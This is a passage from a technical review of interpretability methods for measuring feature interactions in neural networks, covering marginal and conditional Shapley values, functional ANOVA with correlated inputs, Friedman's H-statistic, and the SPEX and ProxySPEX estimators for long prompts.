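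Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as a person's income, from the number entered into the network. That number is a cause of the network's output, whatever causes income in the world. To find its effect, one should therefore set it and let the other inputs vary as they usually do, which is what the marginal average does. This requires no knowledge of how the features influence one another in the world.

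Their simplest example is f = x₁ with two binary features that are always equal. When both are 1, the conditional Shapley value of x₂ is 1/4, although f doesn't depend on it. The same value function gives the pair an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2. Shapley's dummy condition doesn't prevent this because it applies to the value function rather than the network, and x₂ affects the value function because knowing it determines x₁.

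Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear functions of 3 and 10 correlated inputs, and marginal Shapley values came closer to the known contributions than conditional ones did. But the test isn't independent of the method, because they define a feature's correct contribution as its coefficient times its deviation from the mean, which for a linear function is exactly its marginal Shapley value. The simulations therefore measure how far conditional values depart from that definition but can't establish that the definition is right.

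In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional version. They argue that a network's behaviour on impossible inputs is uncontrolled, so an explanation should not depend on it. They also show that someone could exploit this behaviour. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to reduce its dependence on the entry for sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero in the second network, but the conditional values were similar in both.

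The two results describe different facts about the second network. Changing only the entry for sex would no longer change its predictions, but the predictions still vary with sex because other entries carry the same information. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know about this remaining variation. Replacing x₁x₂ with x₁² could hide an interaction in the same way, because it removes the marginal contrast and hardly changes the predictions on real data.

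In a further experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and recorded how much each feature improved accuracy. These gains agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten features. If the network has learned the data well, a conditional interaction can therefore be read as a measure of how much two features duplicate or complement each other as evidence.

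*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In one test, a model predicted which borrowers would default, and the researchers reset up to ten entries per applicant to their average values, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the marginal values to rank the entries. In another test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because the model had picked only some genes from each correlated group and the conditional values spread the credit to the rest.

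Both results fit the definitions. Resetting one entry while leaving the others alone is what the marginal version describes, whereas a biologist looking for candidate genes has no special interest in which of several correlated genes one model happened to use. Chen and colleagues also found that training the model with a penalty that favours sharing made it spread weight among correlated genes itself.

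A borrower who changes something in real life may change several entries at once, and then neither value function is quite right. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead computes the expected output after an intervention sets a feature and changes any other features it causally affects. For x₁ + x₂ with ρ = 0.8, suppose x₁ causes x₂. Setting x₁ to 1 raises x₂ to 0.8 on average, so the expected output rises to 1.8. Setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ at its average of 0, so the expected output rises only to 1. The interaction at (1, 1) is 2 − 1.8 − 1 = −0.8. If a third variable causes both inputs, setting either one has no effect on the other, and the interaction is 0. The interaction therefore depends on causal knowledge that the network and its training data may not provide.

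*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers both the marginal and conditional versions seriously flawed. The marginal version relies on unfamiliar inputs, while the conditional version needs an additional model of how the features depend on one another. Errors in that model add to any error in the interaction. Chen and colleagues found that conditional estimates also converged more slowly as the correlation rose. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing.

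### Known answers for single features, but not for pairs

Most tests with a known correct answer evaluate attributions to single features. Frye and colleagues, for example, built an outlier-detection task with 20 features. In 99% of cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A tree-based detector identified all the outliers, and an explanation counted as correct if those five features had the five largest Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional Shapley values failed far less often.

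The marginal version failed because it mixed features from cases with different hidden values, which produced new outliers. The detector correctly flagged these mixtures, so the marginal values describe its behaviour accurately but explain poorly why the original case was unusual. The task depends entirely on interaction, since a reading of 1 is suspicious only alongside readings of 0, but the test ranks individual features and doesn't check scores for pairs.

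Herren and Hahn show how much correlation between inputs can change the Shapley values of single features. For the function −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the Shapley values are −2, 1.5 and 0.5 if the inputs are independent. With correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, the conditional values are −0.39, −0.03 and 0.41. The second feature's value is now close to zero, although its coefficient is unchanged.

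Fumagalli and colleagues used a function that does contain interactions:

F = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

A fourth input, x₄, was correlated with the others but had no effect on the output. They fitted a model of the correct form and explained its prediction for the input (1, 1, 1, 1). With all correlations at 0.9, all four inputs, including x₄, had about equally high conditional effects on their own. They plotted only single-feature effects, but we can calculate the pair dividends from the function.

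| Value function, ρ = 0.9 | Dividend of x₁ and x₂ | Dividend of x₁ and x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.1 | 0 |
| Conditional | −6.06 | −6.09 |

The conditional version gives almost the same large negative score to a pair that interacts and a pair that doesn't. The marginal version gives the second pair zero, but it also gives the first pair a score near zero. The product x₁x₂ contributes +1.9 to the first pair's dividend and the three-way product contributes −1.8, because x₁x₂x₃ averages 0.9 when only one input is present. These contributions nearly cancel, yet the marginal contrast of x₁ and x₂ is 3.8 when x₃ is present. A marginal score near zero is therefore weaker evidence that a pair doesn't interact than a contrast of zero in every background.

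Larger networks add a second source of uncertainty. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) generated artificial maps with the spatial correlations of real sea-surface temperatures. The target was a sum of separate functions, one for each map cell, so each cell's correct contribution was known. They trained sets of networks on data with increasingly strong correlations and compared the attributions with the correct contributions.

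Stronger correlation made the attributions vary more between networks. The networks seem to have learned different patterns that solved the task about equally well, as could happen with x₁x₂ and x₁². Scoring groups of neighbouring cells instead of single cells brought the attributions much closer to the correct values. Krell and colleagues recommend comparing several trained networks, since disagreement among them can be a sign of the problem even when nobody knows the correct values.

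The benchmark tests only single features and groups, not interactions. Because the target is additive, the correct interaction between any two cells is zero, so the same maps could show how often a method reports interactions that the target lacks. But a non-zero contrast could come from the method itself or from an interaction that the network learned with little effect on its accuracy. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still lists correlated predictors among the recurring limitations of attribution methods in the field.

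### Do two manipulations interact in a model's decisions?

An experimenter who changes two cues and records a network's decisions is asking about the network, so on Chen and colleagues' reasoning the marginal or baseline version is the right one. Janzing and colleagues' argument also applies directly, because the experimenter sets the cues instead of observing them. If the experiment runs all four combinations of the cues equally often, the cues are independent within it, even if they were strongly correlated in the training data. Marginal and conditional averages over the experiment's inputs then agree.

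The objection of Frye and colleagues still applies to the individual combinations. Suppose a network scores loan applications, and the two cues are the job title "surgeon" and a high income. The network gives a score of 0 with neither cue, 1 with only the high income, and 3 with both. The contrast is 2 − s, where s is the score for a surgeon with a low income. If s is 2, the cues are additive, and if s is −1, they have an interaction of 3. When the training data contain no surgeons with low incomes, the conclusion depends entirely on how the network extrapolates.

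The conditional value function avoids this combination. If every surgeon in the data has a high income, it gives the job title alone a value of 3, the same as both cues together. Income has no effect once the title is known, whatever s is. This correctly describes what the title reveals about income, but it does not answer the experimenter's question.

Running the fourth combination answers the question for the network as currently trained. The result matters in practice only if the network is ever used on such an applicant. An experimenter should therefore report how common each combination is in the data, and check whether the contrast persists with cues that occur in all four combinations, such as "teacher" in place of "surgeon". Retraining the network from different starting weights, where possible, shows whether s is stable.

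The other entries in the application also need values. Drawing each one independently would create more impossible applicants. It is better to take complete real applications, change only the two cues, and average each of the four scores over the applications, since this preserves the correlations among the other entries. Sarpong and Commey endorse an earlier recommendation that every paper name the value function behind its Shapley attributions. This is essential for interactions, because the interaction in x₁ + x₂ is 0 or −1.6 depending on the value function.

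## Two correlated binary cues: functional ANOVA for dependent inputs

The variances of the functional ANOVA terms add up to the variance of a network's output only when the inputs are independent. In the previous section's example, x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional terms are 1.8x₁, 1.8x₂ and −0.8(x₁ + x₂). Their variances are 3.24, 3.24 and 2.30, which sum to 8.78, but the variance of the output is only 3.6. The terms overlap because the supposed interaction is a sum of one-variable functions and correlates strongly with both main effects.

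The repair is a stricter definition of an interaction term. For every set S of inputs, the term f_S has to satisfy

E[f_S(X) g(X)] = 0, for every function g that uses only some of the inputs in S

Statisticians call this hierarchical orthogonality. For a pair, it means that neither input alone can predict any part of the interaction term. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the idea to Charles Stone's 1994 work. In 2007 Giles Hooker restated it as the optimisation problem of finding terms that each meet this condition and whose sum is as close as possible to the function, on average over the data.

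For x₁ + x₂, the main effects are x₁ and x₂, and the interaction is zero. These components meet every condition, so they are the only solution wherever the decomposition is unique. However, Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024) write in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* that Hooker's version does not guarantee this result.

The condition applies only to nested sets. The pair term cannot correlate with either cue's main effect, but the two main effects can still correlate with each other, so the variances of the terms need not sum to the variance of the output.

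### The pair term in four cells

With two binary cues, the pair term follows from a few lines of algebra. Let p11 be the probability that both cues are present, p10 that only the first is, p01 that only the second is, and p00 that neither is. All four are positive. Write g for the pair term. It has to average zero among the inputs that contain the first cue and among those that don't, and likewise for the second cue:

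p11 g11 + p10 g10 = 0

p01 g01 + p00 g00 = 0

p11 g11 + p01 g01 = 0

p10 g10 + p00 g00 = 0

Each probability times its g therefore has the same size in all four cells, with alternating signs. If κ stands for the product in the first cell, then

g11 = κ/p11, g10 = −κ/p10, g01 = −κ/p01, g00 = κ/p00

In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) build terms of this kind for any number of categorical inputs and call the division by probabilities an inverse likelihood mechanism.

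The interaction contrast C = f11 − f10 − f01 + f00 determines κ. The constant and the main effects have a contrast of zero, so the pair term must account for all of C. Its own contrast is κ times the sum of the four 1/p. Calling that sum D,

D = 1/p11 + 1/p10 + 1/p01 + 1/p00

κ = C/D

Var g = Σ p × (κ/p)² = κ²D = C²/D

If the cues are independent with probabilities p and q, g11 reduces to (1−p)(1−q)C, the formula from the first section.

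The variance C²/D of the pair term g is also the mean squared error of the best additive approximation to the network, because g is what remains after fitting a constant and one effect per cue. When two cues nearly always appear together or not at all, an additive function can fit those common cases well and make its large errors in the rare cases where one cue appears without the other. This variance is always less than C² times the probability of the rarest cell.

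### One network, four sets of data

The following results are for Network B, which has a contrast of 3.5 between "never" and "boring". Each word always appears in half of the sentences, and only how often they appear together differs between rows.

| Both | "Never" only | "Boring" only | Neither | D | Pair term when both are present | Variance of pair term | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
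| .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 | 16 | 0.875 | 0.766 | 65% |
| .45 | .05 | .05 | .45 | 44.4 | 0.175 | 0.276 | 49% |
| .05 | .45 | .45 | .05 | 44.4 | 1.575 | 0.276 | 34% |
| .49 | .01 | .01 | .49 | 204 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 19% |

D is smallest, and the interaction variance therefore largest, when the cells are equal. The interaction variance in the first row is about 2.8 times that in the second, where the correlation is 0.8, although the network is the same.

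The second and third rows have the same interaction variance, but it makes up a different share of the total because the total variance differs. In both rows, the main effect of "never" raises the score by 1.25 and the main effect of "boring" lowers it by 0.25. These effects partly cancel when the words appear together and reinforce each other when only one appears.

The additive network A has a contrast of zero, so its pair term is zero in all four rows. The conditional value function would give it an interaction of +1.0 in the second row when both words are present. If every cell has positive probability, the pair term is zero exactly when the contrast is zero. A test for "no interaction" that uses this definition therefore remains valid when the cues are correlated. The share of variance explained by interactions depends on the data as much as on the network, so a reader who sees a figure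 of 19% can't tell whether the interaction is weak or the cues seldom occur apart.

Correlation makes the test less precise when the outputs are noisy. For n outputs collected at the rates in the table, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the estimated contrast is roughly σ√(D/n). Matching the first row's precision in the second row therefore takes about 2.8 times as many outputs. An experimenter who sets the cues can avoid this loss of precision by testing all four combinations equally often.

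### Purification

In a model made of main effects and pair terms, adding any function of x₁ to its main effect and subtracting it from a pair term that includes x₁ leaves every prediction unchanged. Part of a main effect can therefore be included in a pair term, and two analysts could draw different interaction plots for the same model.

In 2020, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues published an algorithm called purification that removes this ambiguity. It computes the average of each row of the interaction table, weighting each cell by how common it is, then subtracts that average from the row and adds it to the corresponding main effect. It then does the same for the columns. Centring the columns can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats both steps until all the averages are zero.

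Suppose we put the whole of network B into the interaction table and purify it with the probabilities from the second row above:

| Cell | Start | After rows | After columns | After rows again | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1.2 | 0.150 | 0.195 | 0.159 | 0.175 |
| "never" only | −0.3 | −1.350 | −1.395 | −1.431 | −1.575 |
| "boring" only | −1.8 | −1.800 | −1.755 | −1.719 | −1.575 |
| neither | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.155 | 0.191 | 0.175 |

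The contrast of the table stays at 3.5 at every stage because subtracting a row or column average doesn't change it, but the amount of the main effects left in the table does change. If the cues were independent, one pass over the rows and one over the columns would be enough to remove the main effects. With a correlation of 0.8, each further pass removes only a fifth of the remaining error.

Purification depends on the data, as the variance share does. When all four cells have equal weight, purifying the same table gives +0.875 and −0.875. Ferrere and colleagues note in their paper on categorical inputs that the algorithm also requires the density of the data, which analysts usually have to estimate.

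Main effects can end up in interaction terms unintentionally. In an example by Iwasawa and Matsumori, the function is x₁x₂x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are correlated and x₃ is independent of both. Each variable has a mean of zero, but the product x₁x₂ has a mean of 1. Under the marginal value function, x₃ therefore has a main effect of x₃. When x₁ is also present, averaging over x₂ alone gives zero, so the whole product vanishes. The interaction of x₁ and x₃ must then be −x₃ to cancel that main effect, even though −x₃ does not depend on x₁.

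The term for the pair x₂ and x₃ also contains −x₃. Purification moves both −x₃ terms back to the main effect of x₃, along with 2x₃ from the three-way term, and the total is x₃ − x₃ − x₃ + 2x₃ = x₃. The main effect is unchanged, but the interaction terms no longer contain any of it.

### When the decomposition is unique

How much dependence can the definition tolerate? Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove that a unique decomposition exists for any function with finite variance, under two conditions:

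- Non-perfect functional dependence: two groups of inputs share no information beyond the inputs they have in common. This rules out an input that is a function of the others.
- Non-degenerate stochastic dependence: a matrix that records how strongly functions of one group can correlate with functions of another, apart from what the groups share, is positive definite. This rules out correlations of 1 and also some combinations of weaker ones.

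Two binary cues meet both conditions if each varies and neither is a perfect copy or the exact opposite of the other. Il Idrissi and colleagues also work through an example with two binary inputs. They write the function as a weighted sum of four unknown vectors, one each for the constant, the two main effects and the interaction. This gives 13 equations with 13 unknowns, which they solve with symbolic software. The argument from row and column averages is a shortcut to the interaction part of that solution.

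They also prove that the conditional value function gives the same decomposition only when all the inputs are independent. For dependent inputs, they divide each term's contribution to the variance into a structural part, the term's own variance, and a correlative part, its covariance with the other terms. In the second row of the table, "boring" has a structural part of 0.016 and a correlative part of −0.063, so its total contribution is negative and can't be read as a share of the variance. The pair term has no correlative part when there are only two cues. With three or more, the term for inputs 1 and 2 can covary with the term for inputs 1 and 3, so pairs can also have negative totals.

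Another of their indices measures what they call pure interaction by computing the variance share as if the inputs were independent but kept their individual distributions. For network B this is 65% in all four rows. The index removes the effect of correlation, but it still depends on how often each word appears. In the first section, the share was only 3% when each word appeared in 1% of sentences. The index also gives full weight to combinations that may hardly ever occur in the data.

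A combination may also be missing from the data. If no sentence contains both words, the network gives only three outputs on the data, which a constant plus two main effects can always match. The pair term is then zero, whatever the network would output for the fourth combination. Ferrere and colleagues discuss this case and choose the version without an interaction because it is simpler. This is a reasonable description of the data, but it hides any interaction that only the missing combination would reveal, as with the low-income surgeon in the previous section.

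If one cue is a perfect copy of another, even the main effects are arbitrary. In a test by Ferrere and colleagues, the function was the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, with x₃ always equal to x₂. Their procedure assigned the combined effect of x₂ and x₃ to x₂ alone, because it adds terms in a fixed order, with x₂ before x₃, and skips any that earlier terms already determine.

### An explicit basis and an estimator

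For continuous inputs, we can't list the cells and solve for κ. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* replaces the signs + and − with Legendre polynomials, which average to zero over the interval from −1 to 1, and the cell probabilities with the density p_S of the inputs in S:

basis function for S = (product of one polynomial per input in S) / p_S(x_S)

up to a constant factor. An average over the data multiplies by the density, which cancels the division. What remains is an integral of polynomials, and it is zero against any function that leaves out one of the inputs in S. This is the continuous counterpart of the rows and columns in which plus and minus κ cancel.

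The paper proves that every function with finite variance has a unique and stable expansion in these basis functions, provided that the inputs fill a box and their density is bounded above and away from zero. The result therefore does not cover inputs for which some combinations never occur. The proposed method estimates the densities from the data, then fits the coefficients to the model's outputs by least squares. It keeps only main effects and pairwise interactions, with polynomials up to a chosen degree, and needs no access to the model's internals.

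The researchers tested it on six tabular datasets, using neural networks, boosted trees and two kinds of additive model. For the neural networks, main effects alone explained 88% to 94% of the variance in the predictions on California house prices, census income and superconductivity, while main effects and pair terms together explained 91% to 99% on bike rentals, electrical grid stability and diabetes.

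These results show that low-order terms can be enough, but they are weak evidence that the estimator assigns the right amount to each interaction. Any flexible fit with main effects and pairs could reproduce the predictions about as well, however it split the credit between them. A synthetic test with a known answer compared the estimator's main effects with those of other methods, and all of them correctly assigned almost nothing to an irrelevant input. The largest deviation from hierarchical orthogonality was just under 0.1, where 0 is perfect. The researchers call the estimator a proof of concept and leave the analysis of its statistical error for later work.

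Other networks depend far more on interactions. Ferrere and colleagues analysed a transformer that classifies poker hands and found that main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance in its output, as one would expect when a single card gives little information about the hand. For a network that recognised handwritten digits from black and white pixels, main effects explained 54% of the variance in the predicted probability of a "3". Adding interactions between nearby pixels, up to a total of 10,000 terms, raised the figure to 86%. An analyst should therefore check how much of the output the chosen terms reproduce before interpreting any of them.

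### Friedman's H-statistic

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed the most common global measure of interaction in 2008. Their H-statistic uses partial dependence, which is the marginal value function written as a function of the present features. After centring each partial dependence function PD so that it averages zero over the data, the statistic for features j and l is

H² = Σ [PD_jl − PD_j − PD_l]² / Σ [PD_jl]²

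where both sums run over the data. The numerator is the variance that remains after subtracting the two separate effects, and the denominator is the variance of the joint effect. A second version measures how strongly one feature interacts with all the others together, by replacing feature l with the whole set of other features.

The second version can reveal a feature whose effects cancel out on average. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses a function equal to 3x₁ + x₃ when x₃ is positive and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise, with independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average effect of x₁ is zero, but its H² is 0.9. This value does not show the form of the interaction. Herbinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on noisy data from this function, and their method, GADGET, split the data near x₃ = 0,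 which removed almost all of the variation in the effect of x₁.

With two binary cues, H² is zero only when the contrast is zero, so it also passes the test for "no interaction". Its size is harder to interpret. In the four rows of the earlier table, H² equals the pair term's share of the variance, but this depends on the symmetry of those cells. If instead 20% of the sentences contain both words, 5% only "never", 5% only "boring" and 70% neither, the pair term accounts for 65% of the variance of network B, while H² is 1.52.

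H² is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only when the features are independent, although Herbinger and colleagues describe it as standardised to that range. Partial dependence computes the separate effects as if the cues were independent, but H² averages over correlated data. Subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect can then leave a remainder that varies more than the joint effect itself, so H² can exceed 1.

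In Iwasawa and Matsumori's example, the joint partial dependence of x₁ and x₃ is zero everywhere, while their supposed interaction is −x₃, so H² has a positive numerator and a zero denominator. An unnormalised version avoids the division but would still count −x₃ as an interaction.

The statistic also has the marginal value function's extrapolation problem. In the second row of the table, partial dependence gives the two mixed combinations half of the weight, although they make up only 10% of the data. As an alternative, Herbinger and colleagues discuss accumulated local effects, which average small changes in the output among inputs that actually have similar feature values. Iwasawa and Matsumori prove that this method gives additive functions no interaction terms, even when the inputs are correlated.

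## Long prompts: finding interactions among hundreds of features

Exact Shapley-based indices require 2^n model outputs for n features, which is 256 for 8 features, about a million for 20, and about 10^301 for 1,000. This is why Jumelet and Zuidema kept their RoBERTa sentences to 14 tokens. Even with a single background instead of an average over many, measuring every pair among 1,000 words would take about half a million runs, because there are 499,500 pairs.

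### Estimating an index from a sample

For longer inputs, researchers run the network on a sample of the feature combinations and estimate the indices from the outputs. The simplest case is the Banzhaf interaction index, which gives equal weight to every combination of the other features. For each run, researchers switch each feature on or off by a coin flip. For a given pair of features, they give the output a plus sign if both are on or both are off, and a minus sign if only one is on. Four times the average of these signed outputs estimates the index. The same runs can be used for every pair because only the signs differ.

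The estimate is noisy, however. If the outputs average zero with a standard deviation of 2, then 10,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.08. Adding 10 to every output doesn't change any interaction but raises the standard error to about 0.4. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* describes estimators of this kind as fast but inaccurate. For Shapley interactions between pairs of features, it proves a bound on the estimators' variance that grows in proportion to the number of features.

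Regression estimators such as KernelSHAP-IQ fit a function with single-feature and pair terms to the sampled outputs. They are more accurate with enough runs, but 1,000 features require about half a million coefficients. The common toolkit for both approaches is shapiq, the software package from the first section. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that shapiq's benchmarks had at most 20 features.

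### A two-feature Fourier transform

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, can handle about 1,000 features because it assumes that only a few interactions are large. It writes the value function as a sum of parities:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over all sets T

Each term depends only on whether an even or odd number of the features in T are present. The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the average of all 2^n outputs, with a minus sign on each output for which that number is odd. For network B with two cues, this gives the following.

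| Coefficient | neither: 0.2 | "never": −0.3 | "boring": −1.8 | both: 1.2 | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(∅) | + | + | + | + | −0.175 |
| F(never) | + | − | + | − | −0.625 |
| F(boring) | + | + | − | − | 0.125 |
| F(never, boring) | + | − | − | + | 0.875 |

The last row has the same signs as the interaction contrast, so the pair's coefficient is the contrast divided by 4, or 3.5/4 = 0.875. Multiplying the single-feature coefficients by −2 gives the Shapley values from the first section, 1.25 and −0.25.

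With more features, F(i, j) is a quarter of the contrast averaged equally over all backgrounds. Adding "supposedly" to network B gives F(never, boring) = 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.375 for all three cues. Kang and colleagues list formulas that convert the coefficients into the usual indices, including these three:

- Banzhaf interaction index: (−2)^|S| F(S), which is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 for "never" and "boring".
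- Harsanyi dividend: (−2)^|S| times the sum of F(T) over all sets T that contain S, which is 4 × (0.5 + 0.375) = 3.5.
- Shapley interaction index: the same sum restricted to sets T that have an even number of extra members, with each F(T) divided by |T| − |S| + 1. Here only the pair itself qualifies, so the index is 2.0.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers searched for the dividends directly, but Kang and colleagues report that it failed in practice because it amplified noise. The dividend of five features adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so if the errors in the outputs are independent, the dividend's error is about 5.7 times as large as that of a single output. Such errors shrink in a Fourier coefficient because it is an average.

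### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

Kang and colleagues don't choose each mask independently. They build structure into the masks so that tens of thousands of outputs are enough to reveal which coefficients are large:

1. Set up eight switches, each of which controls a random half of the words. Flipping a switch masks the words under its control, or restores those that another switch has masked. The 256 settings of the switches give up to 256 masked prompts.
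2. Run the model on these prompts and take the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. The result is 256 numbers, each the sum of many of the original coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. Repeat the runs with an extra set of words flipped in every prompt. A coefficient changes sign if its set of words shares an odd number of members with the flipped set. After several repeats with different flipped sets, the pattern of sign changes identifies the words.
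4. Subtract each identified coefficient from the other sums that contain it. Some of these sums then have only one large coefficient left, so the search can continue.

To illustrate the third step with a seven-word prompt, we can number the words from 1 to 7 in binary and use three repeats. The first repeat flips the words whose first digit is 1, and the second and third repeats do the same for the second and third digits. The coefficient of word 5 (binary 101) then changes sign in the first and third repeats, a pattern no other single word has. But the pair of words 1 and 2 has the same pattern as word 3, so interactions require more repeats. SPEX chooses which words to flip with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. The code can distinguish sets of up to about five words, and for smaller sets it can also correct some wrong signs caused by other coefficients in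 the same sum.

Kang and colleagues used three independent sets of switches, which requires 31,488 runs for a prompt of 93 to 215 features and 43,008 for one of 974 to 1,992. The number of runs therefore grows slowly with length. The method is wasteful for short inputs. With 14 features, it requires 21,504 runs, although there are only 16,384 combinations to test. It can also fail at any length if many coefficients are large, because they then overlap in the sums.

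### Predicting the outputs of masked prompts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. The first contained 160 film reviews, which DistilBERT scored for sentiment. The other two, DROP and HotpotQA, each supplied 100 examples for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The features were words in the reviews and in DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. For the question-answering tasks, the value function measured how probable the model's original answer was after masking.

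The researchers used each method to predict the outputs for 10,000 new random masks per input. They measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variance in the outputs that the predictions explain. LIME, one of the comparison methods, scores single features by fitting an additive function to the model's outputs on masked inputs.

| Input | SPEX | LIME | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
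| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | too costly |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | too costly |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |

On inputs short enough to compute the other interaction indices, the best of them predicted the outputs about as well as SPEX. On longer inputs, SPEX's R² was 0.05 to 0.24 higher than LIME's. For the longest reviews, SPEX used 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than the number of words.

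Shapley values did very badly on this test, with an R² of −17 for the longest reviews, but this doesn't make them wrong. They divide the difference in output between the full and the empty prompt among the words, and Kang and colleagues point out that they aren't intended to predict the output when half the words are missing.

### Human annotations and a trolley moving away

In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions that each method found and calculated what share of the sentences in them were marked. At every sample size, SPEX scored higher than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, a similar index that weights all masks equally. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

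In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) question this comparison, although Yu also helped develop SPEX. The annotations are a flat list, while SPEX outputs combinations, so it is unclear how well the two correspond. If two marked sentences state the same fact, their interaction would be negative because either is enough, but it would receive the same score as a positive interaction between two sentences that are useful only together. The annotations also record what a person needs to answer the question, and Llama may have already learned some of the facts in training. The result is therefore good evidence that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but weak evidence that it correctly identifies how they interact.

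Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (July 2024). They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, and added that pulling the lever might cause physical strain. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true. The two occurrences of "trolley" had the most negative Shapley values, and SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among those occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Since these words are typical of the original puzzle, the researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to it.

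The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one prompt, and masking a word does more than remove its association with a famous puzzle. A more direct test would describe the same situation with a different vehicle and a different control, changing each separately and both together. The researchers did edit the prompt directly for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. Many words in the sentence about physical strain had negative scores for this model, and deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gave an extra reason for the correct answer.

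### Boosted trees as a cheaper proxy

Thirty thousand runs are practical for DistilBERT but take a lot of compute for a large language model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by assuming that when a set of features has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. For example, if the coefficient of three words is large, the coefficients of the pairs within it should usually be large. To check this, they ran SPEX on 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until its R² exceeded 0.9. For each large coefficient, they removed one feature at a time from its set and checked whether the coefficient of the remaining set was also among the largest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases.

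ProxySPEX masks features at random and trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs. Each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. Because a tree is a simple function, its Fourier coefficients can be calculated exactly by working up from its leaves. For network B, let the first split be on "never" and the next on "boring":

- Without "never", the outputs are 0.2 and −1.8. Half their sum is −0.8 and half their difference is 1.0.
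- With "never", the outputs are −0.3 and 1.2. Half their sum is 0.45 and half their difference is −0.75.
- Half the difference between 1.0 and −0.75 is 0.875, the pair's coefficient from the earlier table.

Adding up the coefficients from all the trees gives the coefficients of the whole proxy. About 200 of these were enough to predict the outputs nearly as well as the full set.

Trees suit hierarchical functions because the training procedure is greedy. It splits on a feature that reduces the error immediately, then searches for others that matter within each branch. This approach fails on a parity of five features, where the output is +1 when an even number of the five are present and −1 when an odd number are. Fixing any four of them leaves the average output at zero, so the first four splits don't reduce the error, although the five features together determine the output completely. Butler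 and colleagues found in simulations that boosted trees struggled with sums of ten such parities.

A pure product of five features does not break the assumption in the same way. It has only one non-zero dividend, but its 32 Fourier coefficients all have the same size, 1/32 of the product's effect. "Hierarchical" here therefore describes a function's Fourier coefficients, and its dividends can follow a quite different pattern.

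Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews, DROP, HotpotQA and captioned photographs, with 60 to 512 features per input. Their formula gives about 1,300 to 5,300 model runs for an input of 100 features. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of an additive model fitted to the same outputs. On the reviews and photographs, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for the larger image model, because training the trees also takes time.

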